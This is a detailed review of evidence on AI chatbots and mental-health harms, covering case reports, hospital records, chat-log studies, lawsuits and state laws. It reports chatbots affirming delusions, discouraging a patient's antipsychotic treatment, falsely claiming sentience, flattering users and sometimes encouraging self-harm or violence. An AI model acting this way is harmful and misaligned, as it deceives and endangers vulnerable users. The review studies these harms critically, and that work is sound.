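Trials and surveys include too few people to show how often a chatbot contributes to a psychotic episode or a suicide. Most evidence on these harms comes from psychiatrists' reports on single patients, hospital notes, conversations users donated to researchers, and court filings. Nearly all of it is about people who came to harm, so it can show what a chatbot wrote to them but not how often these harms occur.

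### Psychiatric case reports

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is one of the most detailed reports. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department after a week of racing thoughts and grandiose beliefs. He had slept about five hours in six nights. The symptoms began after he took psychedelic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He then talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) about what he believed was a spiritual awakening.

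He later gave the psychiatrists a transcript. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT replied, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." Some of its advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But even after he reached the hospital, it played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and cited the chatbot's advice.

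Doctors detained him, and his care plan barred him from using ChatGPT. He improved over two weeks, but he was also sleeping, taking medication and staying off drugs, so his recovery does not show that giving up the chatbot helped. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode. There is stronger evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment, because he gave its advice as a reason for refusing medication. Such interference would be a harm even if the chatbot did not help cause his illness.

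In another case, the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks after doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have helped sustain his beliefs, but a poor response to the drug or missed doses could also explain why they persisted.

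*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with psychosis after heavy chatbot use. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. However, she also had a week of cold symptoms, a slight fever, total insomnia and confusion that came and went, so a physical illness might have caused the psychosis. Psychosis can also develop slowly, so she may already have been unwell when she sent the first message.

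Shah and Morrin summarise two earlier reports. In one, a medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder came to believe she was in contact with a dead relative through ChatGPT. Her existing conditions may have made her more vulnerable. In the other, a patient became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. The bromide explains the psychosis in this case, and the chatbot contributed by giving bad health advice.

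Lists of such cases can make them look more numerous than they are. The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes a table of cases, but "Case 21" is an expert commentary and "Case 22" is another review, so the number of entries is not the number of patients.

### Hospital records

Searching a whole health service's records finds patients whose cases are not striking enough to publish. Aarhus University's *New research* reports on a study of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. The researchers searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, then read the matching notes. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders.

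These figures do not give a rate of harm. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases. The study's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". That may be right, but some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, so they may also use a chatbot more. The notes also came from people already in contact with psychiatric services, so they are better evidence about existing illness getting worse than about healthy people becoming ill.

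Østergaard argues that enough is known to urge caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This advice is reasonable even without proof of causation, because false reassurance could harm such a patient far more than it would harm most users.

Clinicians outside Denmark have also reported problems. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) says that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to The New York Times, and most of what they reported was negative. Clinicians with an alarming case were probably more willing to talk to a reporter.

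### "AI psychosis" and the rival explanations

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations. Journalists use "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that follow intense chatbot use, but *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, notes that it is not a formal diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, describes it as a term for symptoms that begin or worsen around the time of chatbot use. The label can mislead because it implies that chatbots cause the symptoms, which researchers have not yet established.

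One explanation is that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The best evidence would be a series of patients who became ill after heavy use and had no psychiatric history, drug use, physical illness or earlier loss of sleep. None of the cases above meets all those conditions.

A second explanation is that chatbots worsen an illness that began for other reasons. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Their proposal resembles the loop that Weilnhammer and colleagues found with simulated users, and it fits the case of the man who had taken drugs. Aarhus University reports that chatbot use had probably worsened some of the delusions described in the Danish records.

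A third view is that AI is merely the subject of the delusion. People have long built delusions around new technology. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them. Today, a person who has never used ChatGPT may believe that it is sending secret signals.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* applies similar distinctions to patients with psychotic disorders at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers separated out patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. When psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, they classified the chatbot as a catalyst in a previously healthy person, an amplifier of existing symptoms, a "coauthor" that developed a harmful story with the patient, or the object of the delusion. One patient could easily fit several of these descriptions,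 and clinical notes can show that someone was previously healthy only if the clinician knew the person's history.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that questioned 3,843 adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression were later more dependent on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Psychosis may follow a different pattern. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use started first.

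### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Jared Moore and colleagues, analyzes the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and journalists referred others. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as a claim to be sentient. Its labels agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

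The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so in all but one person's log. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half the logs included invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether AI is conscious.

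One person began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Others devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot into each new conversation, and feared that the company would erase it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages. Romantic messages may have prolonged the conversations, or people may have sent them mainly in conversations that would have been long anyway.

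The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in danger. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm (69 messages), the chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts (82 messages), the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

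The researchers selected these logs because harm had occurred, and excluded any without signs of delusion. The percentages therefore describe only these 19 people, not chatbot users in general. They also can't show that flattery or claims of sentience led to the harm, because chatbots may have written the same things to thousands of people who remained well. To find out, researchers could apply the same labels to equally long logs from users who came to no harm. If chatbots claimed sentience just as often in those logs, the claims would not explain much about why some people became deluded.

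### How user and chatbot reinforce each other

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same group to test whether the chatbots merely echoed users' delusions or also strengthened them. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message, the basic form is:

log-odds = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ is the lingering influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own. Each rises when a new delusional message appears, then shrinks by a fixed percentage with every turn. The β values set how strongly each one counts. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

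The last two columns below convert the researchers' estimates into percentages and odds.

| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Strength (β) | Share left after one turn | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages on the chatbot | 5.68 | 22% | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 1.25 | 42% | × 1.5 |
| User's messages on the user's later ones | 1.01 | 75% | × 1.5 |
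| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 1.25 | 76% | × 3.0 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot affected users less at first, but for longer. The largest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Suppose a man writes that he has found a secret code in the prime numbers, and the chatbot calls it a historic breakthrough. Even if he then asks only for help with formatting, the word "breakthrough" is still in the transcript, and later replies tend to be consistent with it.

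The model predicted users' messages better when it included the chatbot's influence, which is evidence against the view that chatbots only echo users. But the order of messages does not prove that one caused the next. If a user is becoming manic over the course of an evening, his messages may grow more delusional whatever the chatbot writes. An experiment could settle this, but trying to make people delusional would be unethical. The labels were also imperfect, since human raters disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it had marked as delusional.

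If the result holds, a consistent persona can prolong a delusion, because a chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier replies also repeats the mistakes in them. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests with simulated users suggest the same, though replacing one bad reply in those tests improved later replies only slightly. Starting a new conversation would remove the earlier claims from the transcript, but memory software or a user pasting them in could bring them back.

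### Confiding in a chatbot and nobody else

A chatbot can also be involved in a suicide when the user's family sees no sign of delusion or heavy reliance. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had left her job the year before and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she told her parents that she was anxious and sleeping poorly, which they attributed to her job search. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression".

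Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been acting as a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had suggested that she contact 988, the American suicide and crisis line, but it is unclear whether she did.

Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That is possible, since confiding in the chatbot may have relieved her enough to put off a harder conversation. But people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots existed, and without ChatGPT she might have told nobody. Her therapist needed the information in those conversations and did not have it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University,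 told NPR that people who intend to die need contact with a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT can recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones that emerge over time, and that it encourages people to contact someone they trust or a professional. This statement describes the product in August 2026, a year and a half after Rottenberg's death.

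### The lawsuits

Other families have gone to court. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used Character.ai, sued the company behind it after he died by suicide. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), originally published by the newsletter Platformer.

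AI-generated summaries of these cases need checking. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, which is labeled as AI-generated, reports eight suits over GPT-4o and presents them as the reason OpenAI retired the model. In its announcement, OpenAI instead cited low use and better replacements.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about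 its safety. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect. It said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Neither report describes a court finding on the states' claims, which were less than two months old in early December. The claims rest on consumer protection law, under which a state can generally win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that its product caused a particular death. A victory for the states would therefore not establish whether ChatGPT causes psychosis or suicide, and a settlement would establish even less, because it ends a case without a ruling on the facts. Levy (2026) notes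 in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion in a settlement over children's safety.

The lawsuits could still produce useful evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over internal test results and complete conversations, which outside researchers rarely get. Until that happens, the public mostly sees excerpts that the plaintiffs' lawyers have chosen.

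### Twenty-two harms of unknown frequency

The August 2026 review by Diel and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* covers 119 articles on harm. It lists 22 types of risk, from suicidal crises and emotional dependence to targeted marketing and the sudden shutdown of a service. All 22 come from 32 articles that made arguments or summarized other work but reported no new data. Thirteen of these articles mentioned data security, the most frequently mentioned risk, and nine mentioned severe or high-risk psychiatric cases. These counts reflect what experts worry about and don't measure how often each harm happens to users.

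Diel and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how often these harms occur or how badly they affect people. Of the 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to written scenarios, so they could not measure effects on users. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis" were purely theoretical. The reviewers deliberately excluded research on benefits and did not assess the quality of the studies they included. They warn readers not to conclude that chatbots do more harm than good.

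News coverage can be less cautious. Dupré (2026) wrote in the headline of *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. The article was based on a different review, which linked emotional relationships with chatbots to severe outcomes, including suicidal acts, but also reported short-term reductions in loneliness.

### Reports of benefit

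The Danish records also include 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness, compared with the 38 whose use seemed harmful. These numbers are too small, and depend too much on what clinicians wrote down, to show which kind of use is more common.

In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These accounts call for the same caution as accounts of harm, since the students might have recovered without the app. They are also harder to find in official records, because someone who feels safer after talking to a chatbot may never mention it to a doctor and has no reason to file a lawsuit. To compare lives lost with lives saved, researchers would need to follow a large group of users and look for both.

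## Safeguards and laws, and whether they have been tested

Companies and lawmakers have acted without knowing how common serious harm is. Most of their measures deal with suicide risk, very long sessions and people mistaking a chatbot for a person. The few rules on flattery and reliance mostly protect children.

Researchers can test whether a safeguard changes what the chatbot writes or whether it makes users better off. Nearly all the evidence, including the scores that companies give their own models, is about what the chatbot writes. Those scores can be misleading even about that. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests before its release.

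| Safeguard | Harm it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis detection and referral | Suicide and self-harm | Tests of replies to simulated users |
| Routing to another model | Poor replies to sensitive messages | No comparison of users' outcomes |
| Break reminders and time limits | Very long sessions | No trial, and attachment can form in short sessions |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Mistaking it for a person | No trial, and many attached users already know |
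| Age checks and parental controls | Harm to children | No comparison of users' outcomes |
| Alerts to a parent or other trusted person | A crisis that nobody else knows about | No comparison of users' outcomes |
| Human clinical review | Dangerous replies and missed crises | Staff corrected replies in the Therabot trial, but no group went without review |

### Crisis referral and routing

It is easier for a chatbot to refer someone to help than to handle a crisis. The experts on the National Academy of Medicine panel trusted ChatGPT and Gemini to point people to resources, but warned that chatbots do not consistently recognise a crisis and often try to deal with it themselves. In simulated crises, models that recognised the danger usually offered some way to reach human help.

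We don't know how many real users take that route. Under California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), companies must report each year from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in danger or because the software has become more sensitive. It also won't show whether anyone called, which is unknown even in Sophie Rottenberg's case. A company could learn more by randomly varying how it presents the referral, for example as a phone number or as a button that places the call, and counting how many people reach a counsellor.

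OpenAI also switches some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model. A useful test would follow users after the switch, because they might close the app even if a clinician would prefer the new reply.

### Reminders and time limits

A reminder every three hours will miss most cases of reliance. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 50 minutes every night spends about 304 hours a year with it and never sees the reminder. In the month-long British trial, people became attached to a relationship-seeking chatbot in sessions of five to ten minutes. A time limit could still help someone losing sleep, such as a person becoming manic, but no trial described here tested that.

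Many attached users, including the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, already know that the chatbot is not human, so reminding them may change little. A reminder may be more useful to someone who has begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious. But in nearly all the logs from people who reported harm, the chatbot itself claimed to be sentient, and a reminder every few hours is a small part of a conversation with hundreds of messages. Stopping the chatbot from making that claim is a more direct remedy.

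### Age checks, parents and reviewers

To protect children differently from adults, a company must know which users are children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* how companies will learn this under California's newer law on companion chatbots. Operating systems will ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, then pass an age bracket to apps. A company whose chatbot runs in a web browser may need another method. Draft state rules allow facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic proof, but not a user's own statement of age. Adults may therefore have to prove their age before confiding in a chatbot, which could deter people who value anonymity.

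Alerts to parents could have more effect than a phone number, because most young people who use chatbots for support tell nobody about it. But alerts could also make a teenager stop confiding in anyone, and a parent may be the person the teenager fears. Under California's law, if a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must not alert the parent if that would risk serious harm to the child. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) described a stricter rule, reporting that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

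Human reviewers can notice things that software misses, but they would be expensive at this scale. OpenAI's estimate implied that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Five minutes of a clinician's time for each person would add up to 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 clinicians working full time. False alarms would add to the total. A large company could pay for this, but users would have to accept strangers reading their most private messages.

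### Why a single alarming message is a poor trigger

Most crisis safeguards scan for dangerous messages, but reliance and repeated validation may never produce one. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every evening whether her husband's silence means he is angry. Each time, the question is reasonable and the answer is kind. After three months she has stopped asking her husband, but no single conversation would show this. Vecchione and colleagues argue that existing safety frameworks miss such patterns because they assess one exchange at a time.

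To monitor for slow harm, software would have to link a person's conversations and compare recent ones with earlier ones. It might track how often someone returns to the same worry, how late they talk, and whether they mention other people less. Researchers would then have to check these signs against interviews or questionnaires, since someone could be talking later only because they started a night shift.

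Repeated checks also create false alarms. Imagine that software checks each user weekly and wrongly flags 1% of those who are fine. If its errors were independent from week to week, the share of these users flagged at least once in a year would be:

1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 0.41, or 41%

In practice the software would probably make the same mistake about the same people, so the share would be lower. Requiring several bad weeks in a row would lower it further but delay help. With so many errors, a gentle question from the chatbot would be more suitable than a call to the user's family.

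The loss of privacy would be substantial, because the company would keep a running record of each user's mental health. It could delete the conversations and keep only weekly scores, but a score for growing dependence is itself sensitive. Calculating the score on the user's phone would keep it from the company but make it harder for clinicians to check for errors.

The National Academy of Medicine panel suggested limiting conversations or resetting a chatbot's memory every day, so that harmful ideas have less time to grow. A daily reset might interrupt a delusion, but if it also erased the safety records, the company could no longer see a pattern over weeks. Companies could avoid this by clearing the chatbot's memory while keeping a limited safety record.

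### Illinois and the limits on AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it helps with records of a session that they record or transcribe. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or make treatment decisions. They may use it to draft a treatment plan only if they review and approve the plan. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

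The Act exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore fall outside the ban if its maker never describes it as therapy. This is uncertain because the Act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" someone's mental health. If the exemption applies, the law would stop a therapist from giving clients a supervised chatbot like Therabot but let those clients confide in an untested general assistant.

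Nevada also passed a law in 2025 against AI providing professional mental health care, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. MLex reported that Utah instead allows mental health chatbots but requires disclosures, limits advertising, and gives a legal defence to companies that write a detailed safeguard policy. Having such a policy is not evidence that the chatbots work.

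### California and New York

New York and California already require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal messages. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) makes companies take reasonable steps to detect such messages and refer users to crisis services. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) also requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human. This notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243 requires a similar crisis protocol for all users, but it requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are minors.

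California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further for people under 18. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets a default limit of one hour per session and two hours per day, and turns off memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging emotional reliance, using excessive flattery, claiming to be sentient or discouraging breaks.

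Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027, but the law removes SB 243's specific duties towards minors when it takes effect on 1 January that year. California therefore appears to have left a six-month gap. The crisis protocol for all users will continue.

The ban on flattery is also narrower than it looks, because a chatbot can endorse a user's account without praising him, for example by telling a boy "you're right, your mother is controlling". New York's new law for minors uses both "sycophancy" and "flattery" but defines neither. A court may have to decide when sympathy becomes sycophancy, which researchers also find difficult.

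That law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits chatbots from claiming a personal relationship with a minor, asking unprompted questions about the minor's emotions, or encouraging secrecy and isolation. It covers ongoing, adaptive chatbots in general, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. The restrictions apply to every user unless the company uses an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that penalties could include shutting down a chatbot.

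One of its rules bars chatbots from using information about a minor's health or personal life that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session. This would limit the intimacy that memory can create, but it could also work against safety. If a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die, no explicit exception would let the chatbot take this into account on Wednesday. By contrast, California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe.

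| Law | Crisis | Disclosure | Sycophancy | Dependence | Model retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI therapy | No | Consent when AI helps with recorded therapy | No | No | No |
| New York, all users | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Yes | No | Break reminders for known minors | No |
| California, Adam's Law | Yes | Yes | Excessive praise or flattery, minors only | Yes, minors only | No |
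| New York, minors | Bans promotion of self-harm | Bans suggesting it is human | Yes, undefined | Yes | No |

Other states have mostly followed the older model. Every state companion chatbot law that MultiState had counted by mid-2026 in *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) required crisis protocols and reminders. Among enacted laws, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) marked only Washington's as addressing sycophancy. Their list predates the signing of Adam's Law and New York's law for minors.

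None of the laws in the table requires a company to give notice before retiring a model, let people keep an old version or help them move to a new one, but Adam's Law requires a child-safety assessment before an update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance. It is doubtful that this would have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, since OpenAI expected that change to be fairly subtle and might not have considered it material.

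Adam's Law also requires independent audits, with the first due by 2029. Auditors will check whether a company followed its policies and how it tested its safeguards, but the public will see only summaries of the audits. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could exclude many makers of companion apps.

The rules on sycophancy and dependence don't cover adults, who make up most of the people in the research on those problems. The trials of sycophantic and relationship-seeking chatbots recruited adults, and Rottenberg was 29. Once a company has verified that a user is an adult, the rules don't limit how flattering a companion it can sell them.

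### Federal and European rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. According to the National Academy of Medicine, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not federally regulated because diagnosing or treating disease is not their explicit purpose. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, but advisory committees cannot make rules. Adam's Law requires companies to try to stop a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child unless the chatbot is an FDA-regulated medical device and meets federal health privacy rules.

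Congress has moved more slowly than the states. Gluck and Fryc's tracker shows that the House had passed one chatbot bill and Senate committees had approved two others. Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Some state laws may therefore also face federal opposition.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. It also bans manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. These bans might apply to a chatbot that pressures a lonely person to stay, but they would be harder to apply to ordinary flattery. Data protection law can have more immediate effects, as Italy's 2023 order to Replika did.

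### Confidentiality

A therapist's duty of confidentiality comes from the professional relationship. Section 25 of the Illinois Act makes communications between a licensed professional and someone seeking therapy confidential, except where another state law requires disclosure. That section does not protect the same words typed into ChatGPT, because there is no licensed professional. A company's privacy policy may limit how it uses the conversation, but a policy is not a professional duty and does not override a court order.

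A California law will bar companies from selling personal information gathered from a child's chats or using it to target advertising, though they may show advertisements related to interests the child mentions in the current session. The law will also require companies to keep any record showing the risk for at least three years after a parental alert, or once they know that a child has seriously self-harmed. Those records could help a family establish what happened, but the messages in them are less private than a teenager's talk with a therapist.

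### The dispute over restricting access

Supporters of restriction argue that companies released persuasive products to children before showing they were safe. Adam Raine's parents call the protections at the time "vastly inadequate" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Children are less able than adults to recognise manipulation, and a teenager who finds a chatbot easier than friends may miss practice at difficult conversations. These are good reasons for caution, even though studies have not established how often chatbots cause serious harm.

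The Illinois law was meant to protect both patients and the jobs of qualified therapists, according to a statement quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Protecting those jobs does not help people who cannot afford a therapist, though that does not make the law wrong.

Opponents of restricting chatbots argue that it can remove the only help available. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025, and a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were not taking new patients. One person they interviewed could not pay $200 for therapy, while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, a business group claims that New York's law would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools.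 The group represents companies with an interest in the outcome, and the law restricts features rather than access. But the concern has some basis, because companies may find it cheaper to exclude minors, and under Adam's Law a company that does so avoids most of the law's duties.

This objection is stronger against bans on access than against rules about design. A ban would stop a teenager from asking a chatbot for help at midnight, and she may turn to a less careful product. She could still ask for help if the rule only stopped the chatbot from flattering her or claiming to love her. The average benefit in trials is small, so most people would probably lose little from a ban, but some would lose their only source of support. Design rules therefore seem easier to justify, as long as they still allow a chatbot to comfort someone and respond to a crisis.

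Researchers could use the different starting dates to test this. From January to July 2027, teenagers in New York should have protections that those in California mostly lack. They could survey teenagers in both states before and during those months about reliance, loneliness and where they seek help. They would first have to check that the chatbots differ between the two, because a company may find it simpler to make the same changes in every state.
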